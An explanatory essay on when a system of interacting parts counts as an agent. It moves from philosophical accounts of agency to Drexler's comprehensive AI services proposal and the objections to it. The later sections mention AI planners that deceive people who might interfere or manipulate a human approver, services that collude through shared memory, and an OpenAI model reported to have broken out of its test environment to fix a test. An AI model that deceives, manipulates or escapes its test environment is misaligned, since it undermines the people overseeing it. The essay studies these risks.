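# Intelligent systems made of interacting parts, and when the whole counts as an agent

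## What parts, protocols and agency mean

A composite system is a set of components that exchange messages and that people treat as one thing. Firms, markets, ant colonies and most large computer programs fit this description. Many of them do work that takes intelligence, such as finding the quickest way through a city, so people sometimes say that they want, know or decide things. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about when such descriptions are correct. The disputed term is "agent", which means a system organized to pursue goals based on its representations of the world. Whether a system is an agent affects how we should expect it to behave. If the usual path to a goal is blocked, an agent should look for another, while a set of parts joined by fixed rules may just stop.

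Much writing about artificial intelligence starts by assuming a single decision-maker with its own goals, which receives observations and takes actions. A well-known textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defines an agent in nearly these terms, as anything that can be viewed as sensing an environment and acting on it. This picture does not specify what is inside the agent.

Suppose the box is a route-finding service with three components. A map store takes a place and returns the road segments that leave it. A traffic predictor takes a segment and a time of day and returns the minutes a car will probably need. A planner takes a start, a destination and a departure time, queries the other two segment by segment, and returns the path with the shortest total time. If the predictor gives 25 minutes for the six kilometres through the centre and 14 minutes for eleven kilometres of ring road,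 the planner returns the ring road. A driver and a programmer will predict the same route for tomorrow morning, but they can explain it differently. The driver can say that the service wants her to arrive early and believes the centre is jammed. The programmer can say that one line of code adds up minutes and keeps the smallest sum, and that the "belief" is a number the predictor returned.

### Components and the rules between them

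A component is a part that does a limited job and can be described separately from the rest. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1962) used the idea of near-decomposability to explain why a complicated system might have such parts. In a nearly decomposable system, interactions within each subsystem are strong, and interactions between subsystems are weak but not negligible. Simon imagined a building with perfect insulation on the outside, good insulation between rooms, and flimsy partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room nearly even out after a few hours while the rooms still differ, and after several days the whole building is at one temperature. In a table of the heat flows between pairs of cubicles, grouped by room, the large numbers form blocks along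 the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. Each subsystem therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to track how the rooms affect each other over days.

Simon also had an argument for why such systems are common. In his example, two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of 1,000 parts, and the telephone keeps interrupting them. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a bigger one, and joins ten of the bigger ones into a watch, which takes 111 assemblies in total. If each added part carries a 1 in 100 chance of an interruption, Hora completes about nine assemblies in ten (0.99¹⁰), and Tempus completes a watch about 44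 times in a million attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Tempus also loses about 100 parts' worth of work at each interruption, while Hora loses about five. Together, these differences mean that Tempus needs roughly 4,000 times as long per watch. Simon concluded that complex things get built sooner when the stages on the way are stable, though he did not take the number seriously as an estimate for biology.

Simon's "hierarchy" covers any system that divides into subsystems, which divide into further subsystems, even if no part commands another. He held that the whole exceeds the sum of its parts only in the practical sense that it is hard to work out what the whole does, even given the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction. He also warned that complex systems without separable parts may exist and largely escape our notice because we could not describe them, a caution that applies to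 every example of a composite system.

Simon described systems as he found them, while David Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, asked how a programmer should choose the parts when there is a choice. His example is a small indexing program that produces every rotation of each line of text (the first word moves to the end, then the next) and prints the results in alphabetical order. The usual division follows the order of the work: read, rotate, sort, print. All these modules then rely on the same table in memory, so changing how the program stores lines means changing every module. Parnas preferred to have each module hide one design decision. Only the storage module contains the storage format, and the others call it to get, say, the third character of the second word of line five, so a new format affects only that module. He called this criterion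 information hiding. A component's interface, meaning the stated set of inputs it accepts and outputs it returns, should reveal as little as possible about how the component works.

The two ideas are different. Parnas warned that his preferred design might run slowly because its modules call one another far more often than those in the conventional design. So components can depend on almost nothing about each other's insides and still interact constantly, which is not the weak interaction Simon had in mind. Parnas also pointed out that the two versions of the indexing program might be identical once assembled into running code. In that case the division into modules is part of the plan people use to write and change the program, and an engineer who inspected the running machine would not find it. This is a reason to be wary of any argument that a system is not an agent simply because it consists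 of modules.

Programmers who divide work in Parnas's way settle the interfaces before they start. A system runs on a fixed protocol when the rules for exchanging messages are set in advance and the components cannot renegotiate them. The components can interact only as the protocol allows, so the route planner cannot ask the traffic predictor to explain a forecast or offer it anything for a better one. People in a firm can do both. Simon remarked that the formal hierarchy of a human organization exists only on paper, because the staff have many dealings outside the lines of authority.

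### Three accounts of agency

In current AI research, the word "agent" has little fixed meaning. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) cites one paper whose agents are several language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and another whose agents learn to play hide and seek by trial and error. The AI company Anthropic reserves the word for systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools. LangChain, a software firm, uses it for any system in which a language model decides the control flow of an application. Bent proposes minimum requirements: a lasting effect on the environment, goal-directed behaviour over several steps, and a record of the environment's state that persists between interactions. She calls this quality "agenticness" to avoid the philosophical question of agency.

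The philosopher Philip Pettit, who has argued that some groups of people are agents, takes that question up with a very simple case. Picture a robot in a kitchen whose only job is to keep certain objects upright. It scans them, and when one falls over it moves across and stands it up again. The robot has a goal, it has states that represent how things are, and its organization is such that those states lead it to act for the goal. That is enough for Pettit, provided the success is no fluke, and he has two requirements to rule flukes out. Situational robustness means that the robot would still do its job if circumstances were different, for instance if the object fell somewhere else or something blocked the direct way. Internal robustness means that the pattern would survive variation inside the robot, so that its success does not hang on one exact arrangement of its parts. (The second requirement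 bears on the objection that a giant table of stored answers could imitate any agent from the outside.)

The route service does fairly well by this standard. If a road closes, it returns another path. If engineers replace the predictor with another that has the same interface, the service still minimizes travel time, so information hiding provides a kind of internal robustness. The service does worse when a component keeps running but produces wrong output. If the predictor returned zero minutes for every segment, the planner would send cars into traffic jams without detecting the error.

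Pettit looks at how the system works, whereas Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, starts with how someone might predict it. Taking the physical stance means predicting by the laws of physics. Taking the design stance means ignoring the physical details and assuming the system will behave as designed, as we do when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. Taking the intentional stance means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and desire given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. A chess player does this when she expects the computer to leave her knight alone because taking it would lose it a rook. Dennett argues that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense, and that real belief requires nothing more.

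One objection is that this would make everything a believer. We could explain why a lectern stays put by saying it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to remain there. Dennett replies that we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs to fit, so the stance gave us no new predictive power. A harder objection is that this makes belief depend on how clever the observer is. Engineers can predict a thermostat without crediting it with beliefs, and Martians with perfect physics could predict us in the same way, which might imply that we aren't believers either. Dennett thinks the Martians would be missing something real. They could calculate every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors and still fail to see that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. He says we are free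 to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter.

He also allows for degrees. A plain thermostat has hardly any beliefs, because the same device attached to other equipment would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. As a system gains more ways of sensing and acting, it would work in fewer other settings, and its states come to be about something in particular. The planner in the route service is close to the thermostat, because the same code would route data through a network if it were given a different map.

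Jonathan Bennett would ask for more than useful predictions. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* he considers an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, with no single chemical or mechanical explanation that covers just those cases. Describing what the animal wants then groups cases that mechanical explanations would treat separately. One mechanism already explains all of a thermostat's switching, so describing its wishes adds no such grouping. This seems a fair but demanding test for composite systems. For the route service, a description of its algorithm, "it finds the path with the least predicted time", already covers every case.

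The third account comes from the study of living things. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for being an agent. An agent must be an individual, in the strong sense that its own activity marks it off from its surroundings. It must be the source of its acts. It must also regulate those acts by its own goals or norms, so that it can fail by its own standard, unlike a planet, which cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. Gas in a container meets none of these conditions, since the container gives it its shape. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of her tremors, but she does not regulate them by any goal or norm. A kitten warmed by its mother has a norm, the body temperature it needs to live, but the mother does the warming. A bacterium that swims towards its food meets all three conditions.

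Barandiaran and colleagues consider a system the source of its acts when it modulates its interaction with the environment, which means that for a certain time it changes some of the conditions under which they interact. Let *S* be the state of the system, *E* the state of the environment, and *Q* those conditions. The equations d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*) and d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*), both under conditions *Q*, treat the system and the environment alike. Modulation adds an asymmetry, Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), where *p* is a subset of *Q*. A man diving off a cliff modulates his interaction when his muscles push him from solid ground into free fall. Statistical influence is an inadequate criterion because, for most of the way down, most measures can't distinguish him from a man who fell. Energy expenditure is also inadequate, because a gliding bird is acting even though the wind carries it.

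They call a system that meets all these conditions an autonomous organization. It is a network of processes that each depend on others in the network and would run down without it, and it adjusts its interactions with the environment to keep itself going. The route service falls well short of this, because whoever drew the system diagram set its boundary, the company that runs it set its goal, and its components do not decay when the routes are bad. Their account also requires an agent to act as a whole and not be regulated by an isolated module or a central controller, but the route service has a planner that controls everything.

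This does not shut out composite systems as such. Barandiaran and colleagues do not require metabolism, and they mention social habits among the processes that could form a self-sustaining network. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, even argues that their approach can establish autonomous agency for groups and for human-machine systems where accounts based on intention cannot. But it pulls in the opposite direction from engineering practice. Bryson, in *Modular Representations of Cognitive Phenomena in AI, Psychology and Neuroscience*, suspects that when a so-called multi-agent system runs on one platform with a fairly fixed architecture, its builders would do better to see it as one modular agent. For her a fixed architecture is a reason to count one agent instead of many. For Barandiaran and colleagues, whoever fixed the architecture from outside has supplied what an agent must supply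 for itself. Part of the difference is verbal, since Bryson is concerned with how best to build software. The rest concerns whether a borrowed goal is good enough, and Pettit's robot, which has one, shows that he thinks it is. (A further view, which Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, defend, is that every such condition depends on choices the observer makes.)

### A consistent ranking of outcomes

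Economists and many AI researchers define goals more exactly, using a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for better. A rational agent acts as if it maximized expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 under what conditions such a function exists. Their theorem concerns preferences between gambles and has four axioms, which the AI researcher Abram Demski lists as completeness (of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent), transitivity (whoever prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* prefers *A* to *C*), continuity (if *B* lies between *A* and *C*, some mixture of *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*) and independence (mixing the same third gamble into *A* and *B*, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged). *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern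 Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018), a computer-checked version of the proof, states that preferences have an expected utility function if and only if they satisfy the axioms. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The theorem applies regardless of what produces the preferences, so a thousand components whose joint choices met the axioms would have a utility function, while one person whose preferences ran in a circle would not. Satisfying the axioms is a poor test of agency by itself, since a thing indifferent between all gambles also satisfies them, with the same utility for every outcome.

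### Intelligent, an agent, or best described as one

Disputes about composite systems often mix up three questions. The first is whether the whole is intelligent, meaning that it does well at tasks that need knowledge and inference. The route service is intelligent in its narrow field. The second is whether the whole is an agent. The bacterium is an agent by the biological account, but it is not intelligent in this sense. Abel and colleagues think the relation between intelligence and agency is not yet well understood, and ask whether either requires the other. The third question is whether anyone is obliged to describe a system in these terms, even if it is intelligent or fits somebody's definition of an agent.

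Claims about this last question vary in strength. The strongest is that one *must* call the whole an agent, because every otherwise adequate description that avoids the word leaves something out, as the Martians' physics leaves out the order for shares. A weaker claim is that one *may usefully* do so, because the description is helpful, perhaps because it is shorter, though others remain available. The driver's talk about her route service is an example. One *should not* call the whole an agent where the description adds nothing, as with the lectern, or where it leads to false predictions. The driver's way of talking would lead to false predictions if taken literally. An agent that wanted her at the station by nine would have reason to send other cars the long way round to clear her road. The service doesn't do this, since the planner handles each request by itself and cannot trade off one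 driver against another.

Describing a system as an agent can be useful even if nobody has to describe it that way. The dispute over any particular system, such as a committee, a market, an ant colony or a team of language models, comes down to narrower questions, whose answers may support different conclusions.

- Can the whole do what no part can? The route service can: only the three components together yield a route with a time attached. That much is a matter of intelligence, and agency may or may not come with it.
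- Does it keep its goal when its parts or its situation vary? These are Pettit's two requirements, and a system may meet one and fail the other.
- Has it one consistent ranking of outcomes? Each part may have one while the whole does not, depending on the aggregation, meaning the rule that turns the preferences of the parts into one preference of the whole.
- Would it adapt if its actions had other effects? If the service sent so many cars to the ring road that the ring road jammed, a predictor that took account of the service's own advice would change the routes, and one that relied on last year's averages would go on causing the jam.
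- Does calling it an agent improve prediction, compared with what someone who understood the components and the protocol could have predicted anyway?

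## Drexler's proposal of general intelligence as a set of AI services

The route service uses three components to do one job. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks systems built in much the same way could eventually do every job that takes intelligence, and that the result need not count as an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, Drexler (2019) was responding to writers who expected any machine far more intelligent than humans to be a single agent with goals of its own. He thought they were treating AI as something that fills a "mind-shaped slot".

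Drexler called his alternative comprehensive AI services. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a detailed summary of the report, defines a service as an AI system that delivers bounded results for some task, with bounded resources, in bounded time. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report gives the example of a future Google Translate that would still be a translation app even if it handled hundreds of languages and difficult puns better than any human translator.

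### Services that build other services

Drexler traces the expectation that AI will be mind-like to biology. An organism is a separate individual, learns from its own experience, exists continuously from birth to death, and has to look after itself. In his view, AI systems don't need these features. Developers can pool training data from many sources, copy the trained parameters to as many machines as they like, and run a program only when someone needs it. Organisms must also modify themselves and act on the world, while both are optional for engineered systems. Drexler grants that people have argued persuasively that AI development could lead to mind-like systems, by design or by accident. But he claims that most possible AI systems are not mind-like, including systems that together could provide superhuman services for almost any task.

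Drexler counts the development of new services as a service, so a set of narrow services can expand to cover tasks it couldn't do before. Suppose a hospital wants software that reads a new kind of scan. One service turns the request into a specification, others gather data, train a model and test it, and another collects reports of errors once doctors are using it. The set can now read scans that no component could read beforehand, though no component has modified itself. AI research also consists of tasks like these, so development services can produce better development services, and each improvement can help produce the next without any single system improving itself. Drexler concludes that the "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" amounts to the "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual term for AI that can do whatever people can.

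The argument relies on separating learning from competence. Drexler remarks in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a recent summary of his views, that people call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. A person has both abilities. Once developers finish training a translation model, however, it can translate but no longer learns, and learning takes place in the development services instead.

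Drexler also disputes the idea that one general agent would be simpler than a collection of services. The agent would need all the same abilities and some way of coordinating them, and its builders would have to fit everything into one self-modifying unit whose goals motivated all the useful tasks and no others. Calling this unit "an agent" doesn't explain how it works. That is a fair objection to the single-agent picture as an explanation of general intelligence. It is weaker as a forecast of what engineers will find easy, since they may be able to train a system easily even if it is hard to explain.

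### Why the whole need not be one agent

Even if services could do everything, someone might object that a large enough set of them is itself an agent. Drexler had often encountered the view that one "can (or should, or even must)" model a system of rational agents as a single agent. According to the strongest version, which relies on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an advanced system will be rational, so it will have a utility function and will therefore act on the world to raise its expected utility. Drexler's reply has several steps, some more convincing than others.

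Drexler first shows that the axioms are easy to satisfy. An agent that never acts satisfies them, and so does one that acts only once, because inconsistency takes at least two choices. A more useful example is a component that works as a fixed function, such as a translator that takes a string of text and returns another. It can contain any amount of knowledge and reasoning, and a user can judge its output as good or bad, but Drexler holds that merely applying the function cannot violate the axioms. Knowing that a component satisfies the axioms therefore doesn't help us determine whether it has plans for the world.

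This is right about translators but less secure for functions whose outputs are choices. Suppose a fixed function takes two hotels and returns the better one. It might return A over B, B over C, and C over A, a circle that transitivity forbids. Drexler could remove the circle by saying that "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" are different outcomes, but the same move removes every circle, including any in the behaviour of the whole system. Shah makes the general point that all behaviour maximizes some expected utility if we take the definition literally. So the axioms can't support either side until somebody specifies what counts as an outcome.

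Drexler next considers very intelligent components that do have a real utility function. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Writers usually cite it as a warning that a brilliant machine might have a terrible goal, but it also allows a brilliant machine whose only goal is to finish the present translation. Such a machine would have little use for money or protection against being switched off, both of which Bostrom thinks would help with almost any long-term goal. Shah accepts, though, that a rational service with a bounded task would still seize extra resources if they helped. He hopes that a short time limit would leave it no way to get and use them.

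A system made of rational agents need not act like a single rational agent. There is no standard way to combine several agents' utilities into one (the discussion of markets covers the proofs), and game theory shows that rational agents can end up with a result that is worse for all of them. For example, two booking services might work for different clients and watch the same airline's prices. If both check once a minute, each gets a result worth 3 to its client. If only one checks every second, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both check every second, the airline's website slows down and each gets 2. Each service does better by checking every second, whatever the other does, so both get 2 instead of 3. A single decision-maker who cared about both clients would not choose this.

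The example shows that rational parts need not act as one maximizer, which is all Drexler claims here, but they still might. If the builder scores both services on the sum of the two results, checking once a minute gives 6 and every other combination gives less. Two services that can coordinate will then settle on what a single agent would have chosen. Drexler adds that conflict between components is often useful to the client, as when one service proposes a plan and another looks for faults in it. That is true, but it is weaker evidence about agency, because a person who argues with herself before deciding is still one agent.

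The remaining danger is that components might cooperate without the client's knowledge. Drexler replies that fixed functions cannot negotiate or adapt their behaviour to another agent's purpose. This holds for components that see only the inputs for the present task, but it fails once the builder gives them a shared memory, an exception that was easier to miss in 2019. A trained language model is also a fixed function from text to text, apart from some random choice among likely words. Yet two such models can haggle over a price without any change to their parameters if a program keeps feeding them the growing record of their conversation, because each new reply depends on what the record contains.

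Drexler considers his last objection the most fundamental. A client who deals with several services can put a question to one of them and then to its competitor. Modelling the two services as one entity assumes that she can't do this, so that model differs in structure from one with separate services, whatever the services do. This seems correct as a warning to modellers, and being able to compare answers helps the client, because if two price predictors disagree, she knows to be careful. The objection is less convincing as a test of agency. A customer can play a company's sales department off against its complaints department, and philosophers such as Pettit still count some companies as agents. Comparing answers is also less useful if both services run on the same underlying model and make the same mistakes.

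Together, the steps show that we don't have to treat a set of capable services as an agent. Drexler goes further and says that nobody can usefully regard competing service providers as a single agent. His arguments support this where the parts are independent, have different objectives and share no memory. He acknowledges that they don't cover every system that could be built from services.

### What turns services into an agent

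Drexler concedes that people could combine services to produce complex agent behaviour, including a unitary AGI, and he sees no sharp boundary between safe services and unsafe agents. He thinks that services would make such an agent easier to build, and that someone will probably build one unless others actively prevent it. He also worries that interactions between services could produce agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, so it is useful to ask which combinations would do so.

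Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas, inspired by Drexler's work, say agency requires four capacities: goals, situational awareness (knowing what is going on and which facts matter), planning capacity, and implementation capacity (the means to carry out a plan). In a human being these are closely intertwined, but separate systems can supply them. Someone who asks a coach for a plan still supplies her own goals and situational awareness. A publicly traded company has the goal of shareholder value, while its board supplies planning and much of the awareness. A doctor treating a patient in a coma takes the goals from the patient and supplies the other three capacities. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas call whatever connects the pieces scaffolding.

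Suppose a travel-booking system has four parts. A planner takes a request and returns possible itineraries. A price predictor takes an itinerary and returns its likely price today and over the next week. A human approver picks one itinerary or rejects them all. A booker takes the approved itinerary, pays for it and returns a confirmation or an error. The simplest version makes a single pass. The traveller asks for a trip to Lisbon on Friday for less than 300 euros, the planner finds three itineraries, the predictor prices them, the approver picks the second, and the booker buys it. If the flight has sold out by then, the traveller gets an error message and the system stops.

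The builder can then make three changes, one at a time, without touching the inside of the planner, the predictor or the booker.

| Version | What happens when the flight has sold out |
|---|---|
| Single pass | The system returns an error and stops. |
| With memory of past trips | It returns an error and stops. On the next request, the planner ranks that airline lower. |
| With memory and a standing goal ("get her to Lisbon every month, cheaply") | It returns an error and stops. Next month it starts again by itself. |
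| With memory, a standing goal and freedom to retry | The error goes back to the planner, which proposes another airline, a train, or a flight to Porto and a bus, until something works. |

With memory, the system does its job better and no longer fits one of Drexler's trivial cases, because its choices on different days affect one another and so can be inconsistent. But it still does nothing between requests. A standing goal makes it start without a request, but a bank's standing order does that too, and few people would call a standing order an agent. After the last change, however, the system reaches the same result by different routes when circumstances vary, which is Pettit's situational robustness. The change also makes "She will get to Lisbon on Friday, one way or another" a better prediction than anyone could easily get by tracing the code.

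So the system becomes agent-like because it is free to retry and the planner receives the results. The other two changes, memory and a standing goal, affect how much of an agent it is. Without any memory, even of the last error, the planner might keep proposing the sold-out flight. Without a standing goal, the system would behave like an agent only until it finished the current request. With both, it can go on for years, and it might reserve seats early or hold two bookings at once to make the next month's work easier.

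This also shows that having the four capacities is not enough to make a system an effective agent. The single-pass version already has all of them: the traveller's request supplies the goal, the predictor provides some awareness, the planner does the planning and the booker handles the implementation. It is still a poor agent because its scaffolding carries messages only one way. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas claim only that any effective agent must have the four in some form. They also warn that it may be hard to build strong planners without accidentally building in some goal, although people can plan for goals they don't have, as when a homeowner works out how a burglar would get in.

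In the single pass, the approver sees every purchase. Once the system retries, she may get five messages in an evening, and she will be tempted to approve anything under 300 euros in advance. If she does, the loop runs without her. If she keeps reviewing each purchase, a planner that has memory and adapts to raise the share of approved trips may start listing one decent option beside two awful ones. To prevent this sort of manipulation, Drexler proposes training advisers on how well things go if the client takes the advice, without scoring them on whether she takes it.

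### Objections from safety, competition and training

Richard Ngo wrote *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) after a series of conversations with Drexler. He agrees with Drexler that AI services will be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. But he argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

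As for weak services, Ngo doubts that many complex tasks can be split into parts. To write his comments, for example, he had to maintain and revise an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, drawing on much of what he knew. He couldn't see which service would hold such an impression, or how that service would pass it to one that writes essays. He expects systems to be uncompetitive if people must specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it connects to the others, though he doesn't object to modules themselves. Without that requirement, he says, we could call each lobe of the human brain a service.

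The argument for powerful agents is that something has to choose and combine the services for each new job. This overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to follow plans over long periods. If it pursued goals, it would use the other services to achieve them. Shah's answer, which Ngo anticipated, is that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. The disagreement is then about how much performance would be lost by dividing it up. Nobody could settle this in 2019, and the answer probably differs for each kind of task.

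Ngo also expects companies to remove people from decisions. He argues that if a chief executive can no longer improve on the strategy an AI proposes, there is no reason to keep the executive, and the services will consolidate into one system with a goal like maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. Shah is less worried. He follows Google Maps nearly all the time and only checks that it isn't sending him down a closed road, which takes almost no effort, and he thinks an executive could supervise an AI adviser in the same way. Ngo replies that the AI would then effectively be acting on its own, with a human ready to stop it. Humans would oversee the AI as a board oversees a chief executive today, much like the approver in the travel example who says yes to everything under 300 euros.

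The pseudonymous essayist Gwern had made the economic case in general terms in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a reply to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky distinguished a tool, such as Google Maps, which calculates the best action and displays it, from an agent, which calculates the best action and carries it out. Gwern replies that people want directions only in order to reach their destination. He adds an argument from speed: if a human check takes up half the time of each decision, improving the rest of the system can at most double its speed. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later they picked among the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

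Gwern thinks agents will also be more intelligent than tools, because choosing actions helps them think. A system that can decide which data to learn from, how long to compute and when to look something up will learn more from the same resources. He also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, provided it can learn when acting doesn't help, since an agent can always just report its answer without acting. *Tools want to become agents* makes a related argument about planning. If someone asks a tool for the best plan using the resources she has, those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it run as an agent. For example, the travel planner might well recommend that its owner stop approving tickets one by one.

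Gwern's account of commercial pressure is persuasive, and the travel system shows how small each step would be. The argument weakens Drexler's proposal less than Karnofsky's, because Drexler's services may include agents. Shah points out that separate services could improve the methods of thinking and learning, so users would get many of the gains Gwern describes without a single self-improving agent. He still agrees with Gwern that removing the boundaries between services would often bring further gains.

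Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion of the report, asked why anyone would stop at services. He argued that someone could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, give both internet access, and have an AGI. Drexler expected a long period in which people could use services to prepare defences against dangerous agents, but Dai argued that there would be no such period if assembling an agent is this easy. He also pointed out that the complexity comparison shows at most that an agent is no simpler than a set of services, while Drexler's forecast depends on an agent being harder to build.

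Shah first answered that two bounded services joined together would not have long-term aims such as gaining resources. Dai asked what would stop a planner told to cure cancer from returning a plan that involved deceiving people who might interfere. Shah withdrew the claim. He said the dangerous aims would now be in the plan instead of in the service that made it, and he thought this was easier to deal with because people can read a plan before anyone carries it out. That is an advantage only if someone reads the plan, and Dai had imagined a builder in a hurry who had removed that step. Shah eventually called the point an important crux on which Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone. Dai's argument seems stronger, since Drexler concedes in his report that services make agents easier to build.

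Shah disagreed mainly about end-to-end training, in which developers adjust all components together to improve the whole system's result. In computer vision, language processing and robotics, replacing separate hand-designed stages with end-to-end training had brought large improvements. He therefore expected that, for any particular task, an opaque and well-integrated system would beat a transparent collection of services once there was enough data and computing power. Drexler replied by email that a broad range of abilities involves many different tasks, so there is no single "end to end" to train. He thought direct links between, say, organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek were likely to be sparse. He added that whatever connects abilities inside an agent could also connect services, including joint training and messages in the form of vectors (lists of numbers that one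 network produces and another can use).

Shah responded that services connected in this way would lose what made them attractive. In the travel system, the price predictor at first returns a number of euros, and its developers correct it whenever the number is wrong. Then they train the predictor and the planner together and score only the finished trips. If the predictor returns 260 for a 240-euro flight that often sells out, the planner avoids the flight, more trips succeed, and the training reinforces the error. After enough rounds, the number mixes price, reliability and whatever else helps the planner. The interface still labels it as a price in euros, so an approver who reads the number will draw the wrong conclusions. She also can no longer replace the predictor with a competitor's, because no competitor's predictor returns the same mixture.

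One reader of the exchange conjectured that a network of services trained end to end would be equivalent to some utility-maximizing agent. That conclusion is hasty, because a system needs very little to count as having a utility function, and a system trained on a score need not pursue it. But joint training does remove two of the conditions that Drexler's case relied on, separate objectives and independent parts. Two years after writing his summary, Shah expected that at any given time people would use structured systems for the most complex tasks. As data and computing power grew, integrated systems would take over those tasks and structured systems would move on to harder ones.

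### The services model and the AI of 2025 and 2026

The 2019 report's largest omission was the foundation model, a big general model that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written four years later, makes this its main criticism. According to that paper, the report gave the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. Instead, one language model now translates, summarizes, writes code and answers medical questions. After GPT-4 appeared, Drexler wrote that language models had significantly, though not decisively, undercut his argument that a single general system would be the more complicated option. He also pointed out that developers still adapt general models to particular roles.

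His more recent essays describe generality as one role among others. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler (2025) expects large models to act as orchestrators that divide a task, assign the pieces and combine the results, while smaller specialized models do much of the work. He gives the example of Biomni, a working system in which a language model directs 150 specialized biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. He also argues from the computation needed to train a model, which grows with the number of parameters times the amount of training data. The best amount of data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the computation rises with the square of the model's size. With the computation needed for one model with 500 billion parameters, a developer could train 100 models with 50 billion each, which would have ten times as many parameters in total.

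The calculation is right, but the conclusion holds only if the hundred models learn different things. Each model has to relearn grammar, common sense and basic arithmetic, which reduces the tenfold gain. Drexler lists other difficulties, such as finding experts to prepare the training data and getting the models to work together, and he thinks AI is reducing both. Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about specialization. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) argues that no single model can be the best at every task, and compares the attempt to asking a general practitioner to perform brain surgery. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, question whether even humans are truly general. Both papers argue about how developers should build AI and don't establish what most users run today.

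Drexler's *Framework* states confidently that systems with several components have become dominant and that "agentic" workflows organize task-focused behaviour instead of autonomous pursuit of goals. His support for the first claim is a remark by Berkeley researchers that such systems increasingly produce the best results. The remark dates from February 2024, which is old for evidence in this field. Biomni is better evidence that orchestration works, though its orchestrator is a general language model and much of what it directs is ordinary software and databases.

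There is also plenty of evidence against Drexler's proposal. AI companies now sell single models that work through long programming jobs by reading files, changing the code, running the tests and trying something else when they fail. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says the companies are trying to make their models agentic because users want it, which is what Gwern predicted. By the standard of the travel example, such a model is agent-like during the job, since it has a goal, a record of what it has tried, and the freedom to try again. The product still combines a model, its tools and a loop, but nearly all the intelligence is in the model.

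In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) says current systems have "responsive agency", meaning they apply intelligence to a task when someone prompts them or gives them a role. Evolution selected whole organisms for survival, whereas developers select parameters that do well on training tasks and don't score a system's own persistence. He allows for exceptions, which he calls contingent agency. Language models learn from text by people who want to survive and gain power, so some contexts can bring out similar behaviour, and commercial pressure might favour worse behaviour.

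Some of the remaining disagreement is about words. By Pettit's standard, a system can be an agent even if its goal comes from someone else, so a model with a four-hour task can count. Drexler is concerned only about systems with lasting goals of their own. There is also a factual disagreement about whether limiting a system's task limits its behaviour. The If Anyone Builds It page cites o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Its task was limited and its goal came from someone else, but it still used means that its testers had not expected.

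For large projects, Drexler recommends an arrangement that he compares to a human organization. Some AI systems propose competing plans, people choose among them with the help of other systems, specialized systems carry out the parts with fixed authority and budgets, and monitors report the results so that the plans can change. He notes that such organizations have sent spacecraft to the Moon without a unified agent controlling the whole. Yet this design has the same feedback from results to planning that made the travel system agent-like, and an organization that keeps revising its plans until a spacecraft lands meets Pettit's test fairly well. Unlike the system that Drexler fears, this one leaves the choices to people, who can also change the goal, so its safety depends on their continuing to do so.

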